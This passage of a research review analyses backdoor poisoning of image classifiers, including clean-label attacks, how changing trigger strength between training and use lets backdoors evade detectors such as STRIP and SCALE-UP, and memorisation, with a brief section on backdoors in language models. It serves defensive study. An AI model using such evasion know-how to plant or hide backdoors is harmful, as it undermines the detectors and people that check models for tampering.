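Tsipras and colleagues added random noise to their poisoned images before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective because the images became harder to classify, but a lot of noise made it ineffective. Their explanation is that a very noisy image has almost no content left, so the model can learn a weak link between the trigger and the target class, which then fails on a clear image. Adversarial noise works better because it adds features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training.

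Competition therefore explains CL less well than SIG. To the model, the picture in a CL poison is not evidence for "bird". When Tsipras and colleagues removed the patch from 300 poisons, the model misclassified them. So the picture and the patch already competed during training, as they do in a dirty-label attack.

That may be why STRIP loses so little AUROC on CL. But its average AUPRC on CL falls from 72.5% to 46.8%, compared with a fall from 60.8% to 57.7% on BadNets. Most triggered inputs still rank above most clean images, but many more clean images now rank among the most suspicious. Even for STRIP, the CL patch seems to work less strongly on new images.

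The unexplained half of Cognitive Distillation's drop on CL could have at least two causes:

- **The missing noise.** At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the target class carries adversarial noise, and no other class does. A model could learn the noise as a second sign of the target class, and this sign would be absent at test time. The test with 300 poisons is evidence that noise alone isn't enough for the model to recognise the class, but the benchmark used 2,500.
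- **A clearer picture.** An unaltered truck may provide stronger evidence for its own class than a noisy bird provides for a wrong one. The patch would then face more competition at test time than it did in training.

Two experiments could separate these causes. Adding the noise to the test images would restore the first sign, and stamping the patch on new pictures of birds would largely remove the competition. Huang and colleagues report neither experiment.

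Activation clustering's score drops far more on CL than the other detectors' scores do, and its ranking reverses. All the CL poisons are pictures of a single class with the same patch, so their activations may lie close together. The triggered test inputs come from up to nine other classes, each of which may shift the activations in a different direction. Since this detector tends to give higher scores to tighter clusters, it could rank the scattered triggered inputs below clean images. The poisoned share of the target class also falls from half in training to about a third in the test set if all the triggers work.

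The activations still contain useful information. With every worse-than-chance ranking reversed, activation clustering averages 74.7% on CL poisons and 74.3% on triggered test inputs. Without that reversal, the detector flagged 43% of clean images and none of the triggered ones at a fixed threshold on GoogLeNet.

Correct labels alone may not be enough to produce a drop. The benchmark's FC attack also comes from research on clean-label poisoning, yet no detector loses more than three points on it. At least 99% of its triggers work on every network. However, the benchmark's description is unclear about whether its version of FC kept the correct labels.

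### Should a failed trigger count as a miss?

When a trigger fails, the model doesn't give the attacker's answer, so a defender who only wants to stop wrong outputs has no need to block the input. But a defender who wants to know about attacks still has good reason to flag it, because someone is trying to use a backdoor and can try again with another photograph.

Failed triggers also skew the comparison between training and test scores. Every training poison has the target class as its label, and Tsipras and colleagues found that the model classified its poisons correctly, often with a lower loss than clean images. Almost all the failures are therefore in the test score. Leaving failed triggers out of that score gives a fairer measure of whether the detector recognises a working trigger on a new image.

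But this makes the test set different for each network. For CL, it would leave 492 triggered images for VGG-16 and 268 for GoogLeNet, probably those on which the trigger is strongest. The best solution is to publish both scores, as Guo and colleagues did when they tested SCALE-UP at low poisoning rates.

Cognitive Distillation misses many inputs triggered by the CL attack, whether we count all of them or only those whose trigger worked. Huang and colleagues flagged an input if its mask size was more than one standard deviation below the average for some clean training images. With GoogLeNet, the logits version flagged 142 of the 500 triggered inputs. Since 268 of the triggers worked, it missed at least 126 working triggers. With PreAct-ResNet-101, it missed at least 207 of 468 working triggers.

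## What happens when the trigger's strength differs between training and use?

Per-input detectors can do much worse when the trigger is weaker in use than it was in training, even if most of the weakened triggers still activate the backdoor. If the trigger is stronger in use, the poisoned training samples may be harder to detect than the triggered test inputs, which would reverse the usual gap.

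Most tests apply the same trigger in training and in use. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the trigger's strength separately at each stage.

### Training strength against strength in use

Lin and colleagues define a trigger's strength as how much it changes an image. They varied the opacity or width of a patch, the height of the waves in SIG, and the amount of distortion in WaNet. They covered seven attacks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

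For each attack, the researchers poisoned copies of the training set with triggers of different strengths and trained one model on each copy. They then tested every model on triggered images at every strength. The results form a grid with a row for each training strength and a column for each test strength.

The table shows part of the grid of attack success rates, in percent, for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning. A rate near 10% means the trigger has no effect, apparently because the count includes images that belong to the target class.

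| Opacity in training | Used at 0.3 | Used at 0.5 | Used at 0.7 | Used at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 92.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.0 | 10.3 | 46.5 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

At an opacity of 0.2, the patch is too faint for the model to learn. In the rest of the grid, models trained on a weak trigger also respond to stronger ones, which Lin and colleagues call generalisation, but models trained on a strong trigger often ignore weaker ones, which they call overfitting.

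One simple explanation for these numbers is that the model learns a cut-off between the two trigger strengths it sees in training, which are zero for clean images and one other value for poisoned images. Any cut-off between the two fits the training data. Interpolating between the published results puts the opacity at which half of the triggers work at about 0.51 for a model trained at 1.0, 0.35 for one trained at 0.7 and 0.21 for one trained at 0.5, so the cut-off is roughly half the training strength.

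Other attacks show the same asymmetry. SIG succeeded 96.5% of the time when its waves were twice as high in use as in training, but only 19.8% of the time when the two strengths were swapped. Blend worked almost every time when its trigger was three times as opaque in use as in training, and failed completely when those strengths were swapped.

A stronger trigger sometimes works less well. A flower-shaped patch that was 8 pixels wide in training worked on 99.8% of the face photographs at that width but on only 37.2% at 12 pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. WaNet's success rises and falls periodically as the distortion increases.

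Earlier studies found parts of this pattern. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained models on a black-and-grey square, then changed the brightness of the grey pixels at test time. Darker pixels sharply reduced the attack's success, while brighter ones had no effect. Barni and colleagues kept the training signal at strength 30 and raised the test signal from 30 to 80. With 30% of the target digit poisoned, this increased the success rate from at most 73% to between 87% and 92%.

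### Why detection can fall faster than attack success

Lin and colleagues tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on models trained with the trigger at the highest strength. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is brightened. Half of the images in each test set carried the trigger. The table shows the results of lowering the BadNets patch's opacity in use.

| Opacity in use | Attack success rate | SCALE-UP AUROC | STRIP AUROC |
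|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 91.62% | 62% | 80% |

The success rate at 0.7 differs from the 97.0% in the grid, evidently because the defence tests used a separately trained model.

Triggers that fail to fool the model explain little of the drop in SCALE-UP's AUROC. If these failed triggers have an AUROC of 50% and working triggers are as detectable as before, the overall AUROC should be about 92%. Even if SCALE-UP rated every failed trigger as less suspicious than every clean image, the AUROC for working triggers could be at most 68%. Most of the triggers that still fool the model have therefore become much harder to detect.

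An attack succeeds if the trigger's strength is above the cut-off, but a detector such as STRIP can detect it only if the strength stays above the cut-off after the detector alters the image. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the alteration removes 40% of the trigger's strength. A trigger at 1.0 falls to 0.6 and still controls the prediction. A trigger at 0.7 also works on the original image, but it falls to 0.42 in the altered copy and no longer controls the prediction.

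Brightening can damage a faint patch by lightening its black pixels. A fully opaque black pixel stays black, but at an opacity of 0.7 over a mid-grey background of 0.5, the same pixel has the value 0.15. Multiplying by 3 raises it to 0.45, and multiplying by 7 makes it white.

This explanation only holds for a patch with dark pixels. A white patch at an opacity of 0.7 has pixel values of at least 0.7, so multiplying by 3 would make it as white as a full-strength patch. SCALE-UP's score should then drop very little. The patch on handwritten digits was a white square, but the large drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that the patch there had darker pixels or that the implementation scaled the images differently.

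Lin and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activations on clean and triggered images. The two sets of activations overlapped more as the trigger became weaker. A weak trigger can therefore change the prediction while leaving the network closer to its normal state.

SCALE-UP also scored only 70% to 84% against five other triggers, at reduced strengths where they still worked 82% to 95% of the time. STRIP did no better than guessing against a weakened WaNet trigger that worked 92.5% of the time. But STRIP also failed against WaNet in Guo and colleagues' ordinary test, so this result isn't evidence that weakening the trigger caused the failure.

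Even a reliable trigger that is the same in training and use can be easy to hide by blending another picture into the input. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) used objects that people wore as triggers for face-recognition models. Sunglasses and an outlined face tattoo each worked at least 94% of the time on all three networks. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, STRIP caught only 41% of inputs with the sunglasses and 11% of those with the tattoo. Wenger and colleagues found that STRIP's blending makes these objects less visible.

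### Weak training triggers and reversed gaps

Weakening the trigger in training makes the poisons harder to find. Lin and colleagues compared poisons with triggers at or near full strength to poisons with weaker triggers. For the weaker ones, they used a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The table gives the percentage of poisons that two training-set detectors caught. The Compress attack uses the traces of JPEG compression as its trigger.

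| Attack | Spectral signatures, strong poisons | Spectral signatures, weak poisons | Anti-Backdoor Learning, strong poisons | Anti-Backdoor Learning, weak poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, opacity | 98.6 | 12.8 | 94.6 | 12.9 |
| BadNets, size | 86.6 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| Blend | 88.0 | 53.7 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| SIG | 83.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 11.0 |
| Compress | 69.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 86.0 | 76.0 | – | – |

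The weakened poisons still produced working backdoors, with success rates of 73% for WaNet and at least 82% for the others. Spectral signatures lost most of its effectiveness only against the fainter BadNets patch, while Anti-Backdoor Learning failed almost completely against Blend and Compress.

Lin and colleagues report that the silhouette score of activation clustering's clusters fell from 0.53 to 0.15 for the BadNets patch. That is about the lowest score that Chen and colleagues usually found in poisoned classes. WaNet's score fell only from 0.58 to 0.45, still far above that of a clean class.

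These results cover only the poisoned training samples. For the gap to reverse, the same detector must score higher on the stronger triggered inputs than on the weak poisons. The activation results make this plausible. In a model trained at an opacity of 0.4, the backdoor neurons separated triggered images from clean ones more clearly as the opacity in use rose to 1.0. A detector that relies on those neurons should therefore detect full-strength triggers more easily than the weak poisons used in training.

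But this is still an inference, because Lin and colleagues tested the input detectors only on models trained at the highest strength and did not score one detector on both weak poisons and strong test inputs. Their neuron comparison also used a method designed to find the neurons involved in a backdoor. Spectral signatures and activation clustering use the activations of a whole layer, where a stronger signal in a few neurons may matter less.

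Attackers can deliberately make the trigger's strength differ between training and use. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses such a difference in attacks designed to evade training-set detectors.

Weak poisons can make a backdoored model easier to detect. Lin and colleagues tested FeatureRE, a tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger from a model. Its average score crossed the threshold for a backdoor when the training patch had an opacity of 0.5 or less, but not at higher opacities. A defender who misses weak poisons in the training data may therefore still find the backdoor by inspecting the model.

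### How triggers change by accident

A trigger's strength can also change unintentionally. Cameras and websites compress and resize images, and a physical trigger looks different when the lighting, distance or angle changes.

Resizing an image can almost disable a small patch trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, shrank triggered CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels and padded them back to their original size. The BadNets attack succeeded on every image before this change. Shrinking by two pixels cut its success rate to 23% on one network and 15% on another, and shrinking by four cut it to under 2% on both. The standard attack also failed when the researchers photographed printed images from near and far.

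Changes in strength are only part of the cause, because the random padding also moves the patch. In experiments from 2020, moving a patch by two or three pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

Larger objects can still work as triggers after much more image degradation. Wenger and colleagues added blur, JPEG compression or random noise to the test photographs, without changing the models. Sunglasses and bandanas remained effective triggers even when the degradation noticeably reduced the models' accuracy on clean faces. Some smaller triggers gradually became less effective as accuracy fell. The training photographs came from varied indoor and outdoor settings, and the researchers also flipped, rotated and shifted them during training. This variety probably taught the models to tolerate changes in the trigger.

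Camera distance and angle affect physical triggers even without later image processing. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports tests on object-detection models with the camera one to five metres from the trigger and at angles from 15° to 165°. Fixed-pattern triggers became significantly less successful as distance and angle changed.

Lin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with physical triggers as with digital ones. They trained models on digital triggers, then tested them with stickers of various sizes and sheets of translucent pink plastic. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger, and failed when it was smaller or fainter.

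These experiments measured whether accidental changes stopped the attack, but not whether they hid it from a detector. The opacity results suggest that moderate damage could leave a trigger strong enough to work but too weak for a detector to recognise reliably.

### What a test with matching triggers measures

A detector's score on training poisons depends on the trigger's strength in training, r. Its score on triggered inputs depends on both r and the strength in use, u. The training-test gap is therefore

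gap(r, u) = AUROC_train(r) − AUROC_test(r, u).

A test with identical triggers sets u = r and measures one point of the grid, so it can't show how quickly the gap changes away from that point.

For SCALE-UP, the change could be large. Lin and colleagues did not test it on training poisons, but per-input detectors usually score about the same on poisons and test inputs when the triggers match. If SCALE-UP also scores 96% on the full-strength poisons, its gap is zero at u = 1.0 and 34 points at u = 0.7. The 34-point gap is more than twice the largest average gap in the 2023 benchmark.

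Nothing in the benchmark's description suggests that the triggers were weaker in the test set, except that the CL test images probably lacked the adversarial noise, so we can't conclude that differences in strength caused the benchmark's gaps. Its averages may underestimate the drop a defender would see when cameras, compression or attackers weaken the trigger.

Triggers can also differ in ways other than strength. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies still use the same trigger in training and at test time, and that even Lin and colleagues mainly vary the strength of a single trigger. A patch that moves or changes shape may keep its full strength and still fall outside what the model learned, so testing a grid of strengths can't predict how well the attack or the detector will work.

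## Are training poisons easier to find because the model has memorised them?

Memorisation is probably not the main cause of the training-test gap for per-input detectors, but existing results don't rule it out for feature-statistics detectors or clean-label attacks. It is a plausible cause because the model was trained on the images that a training-set detector examines, but not on triggered test inputs.

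### Memorising an image or learning a rule

The hypothesis has two steps. The first is that the model has a lower loss on its training poisons than on new images with the same trigger, so it gives the poisons a higher probability (its confidence) of being in the target class. The second is that this difference makes the poisons easier to tell apart from clean images.

For a single poison x, one could check the first step by training twice, with and without that image, and computing

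m(x) = L(f₋(x), t) − L(f₊(x), t),

where t is the target class, L the loss, f₊ the model trained on the full dataset and f₋ the model trained on everything except x. If m(x) is large, the model has memorised the image. If it is near zero, the other poisons have already taught the model that the trigger means "bird", and x gets a low loss either way.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, make a similar distinction for language models. A model that completes a stranger's address after seeing its first words has memorised a whole training sample. A backdoored model has instead memorised an element that many samples share, such as the odd word "tf" in film reviews that the attacker labelled "positive". In their definition, a model has memorised a trigger e with strength β if

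Pr[M(x ⊕ e) = t] ≥ β

for texts x that lack the trigger and that the model M does not already assign to the target class, where x ⊕ e is the text with the trigger added. This is almost the definition of the attack success rate. A strongly memorised trigger, in this sense, is a rule that works on new inputs.

They also prove an upper bound on the expected loss for new triggered texts, which falls as the trigger appears in a larger share of the training samples. A more frequent trigger therefore limits how much higher the loss can be on new inputs than on poisons, although the actual loss may be below the bound. In the 2023 image benchmark, each CIFAR-10 poison is a different picture, but the attack's trigger appears on 2,500 pictures.

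Their defence looks for the shared element directly. It lists words, sentences, grammatical structures and styles that recur often in the training data, then checks whether adding one of them to other texts pushes the model towards a single label. Removing the samples that contain such elements and retraining the model cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 8.34 and accuracy by 0.85%. The defence works without checking whether the model has memorised a particular sample.

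### Detectors that use the training record

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and recorded the loss during training. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisons than on clean images. For six of the nine, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two passes through the training set.

The difference doesn't last. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore changes the loss in the first stage of training to

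sign(L − γ) · L, with γ = 0.5.

While the loss on an image is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign of the gradient is flipped so that training raises it again. This keeps the loss on clean images near the threshold, but the loss on many poisons falls too quickly to be held there. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and the second stage trains the model to get those images wrong. This broke the backdoor even when half the dataset was poisoned.

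In their benchmark, Huang and colleagues used only the detection part and scored each image by its average loss over the first 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 97.4% for SIG and 90.9% for CL, the two clean-label attacks, but only 56.7% for WaNet.

Such fast learning suggests that the model is learning a rule more than memorising images. After two epochs at 10% poisoning, it has seen each poison twice but the trigger 10,000 times. The loss could hardly reach zero so soon unless learning from one poison also helped the model fit the others. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore mainly detects how quickly the model learns the trigger.

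Whether poisons have a lower loss than clean images depends on the attack. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), found that poisons had the lower loss when the trigger was a simple white square that worked on images of any class. When the trigger worked only on images from one class, the poisons often had the higher loss. In the clean-label attack Narcissus, with 0.05% of the data poisoned, their loss was always higher.

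Their detector, Telltale, therefore looks at the shape of the loss curve instead of its height:

1. Train the model normally and record the loss on each sample after every epoch.
2. Discard the part of the record from before the validation loss levels off.
3. Compress the rest with a neural network designed for time series, and use a Fourier transform to describe it as a sum of waves.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

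In one test with a BadNets trigger and 120 epochs of training, Telltale used a record that began at epoch 93, so it ignored the early period on which Anti-Backdoor Learning depends. With 1% poisoning, Telltale caught 99.9% of the BadNets poisons and flagged 0.17% of clean images. Across all their tests, Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.5% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61%.

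Telltale is more likely to benefit from memorisation, because late in training a model has already learned the easy rules and is still fitting individual difficult images. But the published curves compare poisons with clean training images, not with new triggered images, so they can't show how much of the signal comes from the trigger alone.

Neither detector has a direct test-time version, since a new input has no training history. A defender who saved the model after every epoch could run the new input through each copy and plot the loss for the predicted class. That curve would show how the model learned to recognise the trigger, but not how it fitted that image.

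### Switching off parts of the network

Prediction-shift detection needs only the finished model to score an image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. With a suitable dropout rate, the model changes its prediction for about 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images, almost always to the target class, while its predictions for poisons hardly change. The score is the resulting fall in confidence,

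PSU(x) = P(x) − (1/k) · [P₁(x) + … + P_k(x)],

where P(x) is the full network's confidence in its predicted class and Pᵢ(x) the probability that it gives the same class in the i-th run with dropout. A low score is suspicious. If confidence falls from 99% to 10% for a clean truck and from 99% to 98% for a poison, the scores are 0.89 and 0.01.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the network's connections. Dropout removes much of the information that distinguishes a truck, so strong connections to the target class determine the prediction. The model had already assigned the poisoned sample to that class, so its prediction stays the same. This explanation should apply equally to a new truck image with the trigger.

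Their experiments cover three of the four groups needed to test the memorisation hypothesis:

| | Used in training | Not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| With trigger | Training poisons | Triggered test inputs (not compared) |
| Without trigger | Clean training images | Clean validation images |

The results do suggest that the model has memorised clean images. The detector sets its threshold so that 25% of clean validation images fall below it and are flagged. If clean training images behaved the same way, it would flag 25% of those too, but it flagged far fewer (see the next table).

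| Dataset | Poisons caught | Clean training images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% |

The figure was below 25% for all 21 combinations of dataset and attack. This is probably because the model starts out more confident about images it trained on, so its confidence has further to fall. If the model gives a new photograph a probability of 60%, the score can't exceed 0.6. Memorising clean images therefore seems to help this detector on training data, because it moves their scores further from those of the poisons.

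### What the theory implies

Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which we can assign any labels, one per set, and still find an available model that gives every input its set's label and classifies ordinary data correctly. The sets must lie outside the ordinary data, as triggered images do.

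For two classes and a learner that minimises training error, they prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is at least one. In one example, the models are linear classifiers and the data occupy only s of the d available dimensions, so the capacity is at least d − s and an attacker can use an unused direction as the trigger. If images with 3,072 colour values varied in only 1,000 dimensions, the capacity would be at least 2,072. In another example, the data fill the whole space and the capacity is zero, so no attack can work.

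Despite its name, this capacity is about rules. The model has to "memorise" the set of all triggered inputs, including those it has never seen. Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if the trigger works on a share of at least 1 − ε of new inputs from the other class. The number of poisons that guarantees this is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available models are, and δ the permitted chance of failure. The model makes no errors on the poisons and errs from the attacker's point of view on at most a share ε of new triggered inputs. In this theory, the difference in error is therefore at most ε, and doubling the poisons roughly halves that limit.

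This doesn't settle the question for large image networks, because their VC dimension is so large that the formula guarantees little with 2,500 poisons. The formula also concerns only predicted labels, and a model could assign the target class to both poisons and triggered test images but with more confidence for the poisons.

Manoj and Blum also show that, under further assumptions, finding poisons in a training set is nearly equivalent to learning a model that resists the trigger on new inputs. This result doesn't imply that a given detector will score higher on poisoned training samples than on triggered test inputs, or the reverse.

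Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024), argue that an attack can succeed on new inputs only if the model is confident about its training poisons. Their theorem has the form

R(gₐ) − R(g) ≤ G + 2 · Σ a_z |L(g(x), z) − L(gₐ(x), t)|,

where g is the clean model, gₐ the backdoored one and R the expected loss on ordinary data. The sum runs over the poisoned images x, with z the original class of each and a_z the share of that class that the attacker poisoned. G depends on the flexibility of the models and the number of samples. Wang and colleagues take a larger left-hand side as a sign that the attack may succeed more often. If there are few poisons and the loss on them hardly changes, a strong attack is unlikely.

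The theorem assumes the trigger is small enough to ignore, so it treats a truck with the trigger and the same truck without it as the same input, and can't compare a poison with a new triggered image. The experiment is more informative. Confidence on the poisons and the attack's success rate on new triggered inputs rose together as the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack increased. At an 85% success rate, average confidence was 0.95 on poisons and 0.92 on clean training images of the target class.

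A model that only memorised its poisons could be very confident about them even if the attack failed on new triggered inputs. The joint rise in confidence about the poisons and attack success on new inputs is better evidence that the model applies the same rule to both, though it may still be somewhat more confident about the poisons.

The small difference between 0.95 and 0.92 shows another problem for the hypothesis. The model also fits clean training images, so a detector that relied only on confidence would have little to separate them from the poisoned ones. New clean images usually get lower confidence, so a triggered input could stand out more at test time, which would reverse the gap.

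### Evidence from existing detectors

The dirty-label results are the main evidence against memorisation as a general cause. On triggered test inputs, STRIP scores only 0.7 points lower than on poisoned training samples, and the logits version of Cognitive Distillation scores 0.1 points higher. Both detectors depend on how the attacked model responds, so if memorisation strongly affected their scores, the difference should be larger unless something cancels the effect.

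Memorising the clean images could make them look more suspicious, which would offset any advantage from memorising the poisons. STRIP may also be insensitive to the effect, since blending in another photograph disturbs the details that a model would have memorised. The small gaps therefore show that memorisation makes little net difference to these scores, but they don't rule out that it happens.

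The trigger-removal test in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* is more direct. The model misclassified the clean-label poisons after the trigger patch was removed, although almost all of each picture was unchanged. If it had memorised whole pictures, it should still have recognised many of them.

Memorisation can't explain the Frequency detector's drop on CL, because that detector never uses the attacked model. It could contribute to the part of Cognitive Distillation's drop on CL that failed triggers don't explain, since CL poisons are deliberately hard to recognise and a model may fit such images partly by memorising them. Memorisation may also contribute to the drop in the feature-statistics detectors, because training brings the activations of the training images close together.

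Training-set results for SCALE-UP's score show how easily other weaknesses can be mistaken for effects of memorisation. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often predictions on CIFAR-10 training images stayed the same when the images were brightened by factors of 2 to 12. The AUROC was 83.2% for BadNets, 72.6% for WaNet and 50.3% for Blend. Guo and colleagues reported 97.1% for BadNets and 91.8% for WaNet on test inputs, so comparing the two studies would suggest that triggered test inputs are much easier to detect than poisoned training samples, the opposite of what memorisation would predict.

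A model that has memorised its clean images might indeed keep its predictions for them when they get brighter. At a threshold of 0.5, the score flagged about 18% of clean training images on CIFAR-10. But the causes that Pal and colleagues identify come from the brightening itself:

- Some triggers disappear when pixel values reach their maximum, or merge with a bright background. The Blend trigger practically vanishes at a factor of 7.
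- Dark objects in clean images can keep their shape even at high factors, so the model still recognises them.
- Some clean images turn completely white, and the model happens to assign the white image to the original class.

All three would affect new images as well. Pal and colleagues' detector, MSPC, changes the score to deal with them. It learns a single mask for the part of the image where the trigger acts, darkens the image slightly and brightens only the masked part. It counts each unchanged prediction as +1 and each changed one as −1, and the defender flags images with a positive average. On the training set, this raised the AUROC for Blend from 50.3% to 95.3%. The original score's poor result therefore depended more on how it altered the images than on what the model had memorised.

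### Training on half of the poisons

The usual comparison between a training set and a test set changes several things at once: the photographs, the clean images around them and sometimes the source of the labels. An experiment could isolate memorisation by making all the poisons in the same way and training on only half of them:

1. Choose 5,000 images at random from the non-target classes of the CIFAR-10 training set, add the trigger and change the labels to the target class.
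2. Split these poisons at random into halves A and B.
3. Train a model on half A and the remaining clean images, leaving out half B entirely.
4. Score both halves with the same detector, against the same clean images C.
5. Swap the halves, train again and average the results over several runs.

Since chance alone decides which half a poison belongs to, any consistent difference must come from training on it. If T stands for ordinary triggered test inputs and C′ for clean test images, the whole gap splits into two parts:

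gap = [AUROC(A, C) − AUROC(B, C)] + [AUROC(B, C) − AUROC(T, C′)].

The first bracket is the effect of training on the poisons, and the second is everything else. With 2,500 poisons in each half and an AUROC near 95%, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a memorisation effect of one or two points would be detectable.

For spectral signatures, the experimenter should compute the class mean and the direction v from the training images alone, then measure the held-out poisons against them, because adding half B to the class would change these statistics. For activation clustering, the experimenter should likewise fix the cluster centres using only the training images. Both halves should keep the target class as their label, so that wrong predictions can't affect the result.

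The same design would separate the possible causes of the drop on CL. The held-out poisons would be birds with adversarial noise and a patch, like those in training. If Cognitive Distillation scored about 98.8% on them, as it did on the training poisons in the benchmark, memorisation would explain almost none of the drop. A score near 85.3%, its result on test inputs, would make memorisation the main cause. The poisoning rate would have to be below 5%, because training on 2,500 poisoned birds and holding out another 2,500 would use all 5,000 and leave no clean ones. With 1,000 in each group, 3,000 clean birds would remain.

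Saving the model after every epoch would extend the test to the detectors that use training history. Running half B through the saved copies would give a loss curve for each held-out poison. If the curves for A and B fell together during the first 20 epochs, Anti-Backdoor Learning would be detecting the rule. If they separated later, the losses that Telltale uses would contain information about individual images.

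The experiment should also vary the number of poisons, since 25 triggered images give a model less chance to learn a general rule than 2,500 do. Attacks with decoys, such as Adaptive-Blend, would be another demanding case. Adaptive-Blend adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. Unless the decoys differ from the poisons in some other way, the model can fit both only by memorising individual images, and the difference between the two halves should then be largest.

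## Do new clean inputs raise more false alarms?

New clean inputs clearly raise more false alarms for activation clustering on at least some networks, but there is little sign of this for STRIP and Cognitive Distillation. When Huang and colleagues set thresholds using clean training images, Cognitive Distillation flagged about as many new clean images as would be expected under a normal distribution for ten of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks.

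### How clean inputs alone can lower a score

AUROC compares triggered samples with clean ones, so it can fall when only the clean ones change. In the invented example below, higher scores are more suspicious, and the defender flags everything above 1. Training scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for clean images and 3 for poisons.

| What changes at test time | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms |
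|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Clean scores rise by 0.5 | 96.1% | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| Clean scores spread out (standard deviation 1.5) | 95.2% | 97.7% | 25.2% |
| Clean and triggered scores both rise by 0.5 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 30.9% |

False alarms nearly double in both the second and last rows. AUROC falls by only two points in the second row. It stays the same in the last row because the ranking hasn't changed.

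A detector's false alarm rate on clean training images may not predict its rate on new clean images, because the model has already fitted the training images. New images vary more within a class, which would raise the false alarm rate for spectral signatures. The model is also less confident in them, which could lower the rate for STRIP.

### Thresholds set on training images

Huang and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each detector's scores on 1% of the clean training set, about 475 images for CIFAR-10. They placed the threshold one standard deviation from the mean and applied it to the test set. If the scores were normally distributed and new clean images scored like the training images, about 16% of the new images would fall beyond the threshold.

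The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each detector flagged. The ranges cover five networks.

| Detector | BadNets | All CIFAR-10 attacks except FC | FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation, logits | 11–16 | 11–17 | 33–37 |
| Cognitive Distillation, features | 8–16 | 8–17 | 28–33 |
| STRIP | 9–11 | 8–15 | 17–23 |
| Activation clustering | 38–68 | 35–68 | 90–99 |
| Spectral signatures | 65–79 | 56–81 | 73–85 |

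For Cognitive Distillation and STRIP, the thresholds seem to carry over well to new clean inputs, except with FC. The evidence is indirect because Huang and colleagues don't report how many clean training images fell beyond the same thresholds. STRIP's low false alarm rates could mean that new images look less suspicious than training images, or just that its scores aren't normally distributed.

A threshold can give the expected false alarm rate on new clean inputs and still miss triggered ones. Against BadNets on a PreAct-ResNet-101, the logits version of Cognitive Distillation flagged the expected 15% of clean images but only 44% of triggered ones.

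The rates for activation clustering and spectral signatures are harder to interpret. Both methods give suspicious samples high scores, so their thresholds should lie above the mean. But Huang and colleagues describe the threshold as one standard deviation below the mean for every method. If they used that threshold and flagged everything above it, normally distributed scores would give 84% false alarms. The high rates for spectral signatures would then not be evidence that new images score differently.

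Activation clustering's threshold failed to carry over to new clean images on at least one of two networks. Against BadNets, it flagged 68% of clean images with a VGG-16 and 38% with MobileNetV2. In any distribution, at most half of the values lie a standard deviation or more above the mean, and at most half lie that far below it. A false-alarm rate well over 50% with a threshold above the mean, or well under 50% with a threshold below it, therefore means that the scores of new clean images follow a different distribution. One of the two networks meets this condition whichever side of the mean the threshold was on, and both rates are too far from 50% to be sampling error.

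The same argument can't settle the question for spectral signatures, because all of that method's rates are above 50%. But its threshold was useless either way, since against BadNets it flagged an average of 72% of clean images and 67% of triggered ones.

A detector can separate triggered images from clean ones well and still raise many false alarms if its threshold is poorly set. With a ResNet-18, the logits version of Cognitive Distillation had a test AUROC of 99.7% against FC, yet it flagged 35% of clean images. That AUROC implies that a threshold allowing 10% false alarms would have caught at least 96% of the triggered images. Here, the threshold was poorly set because it was based on the training images.

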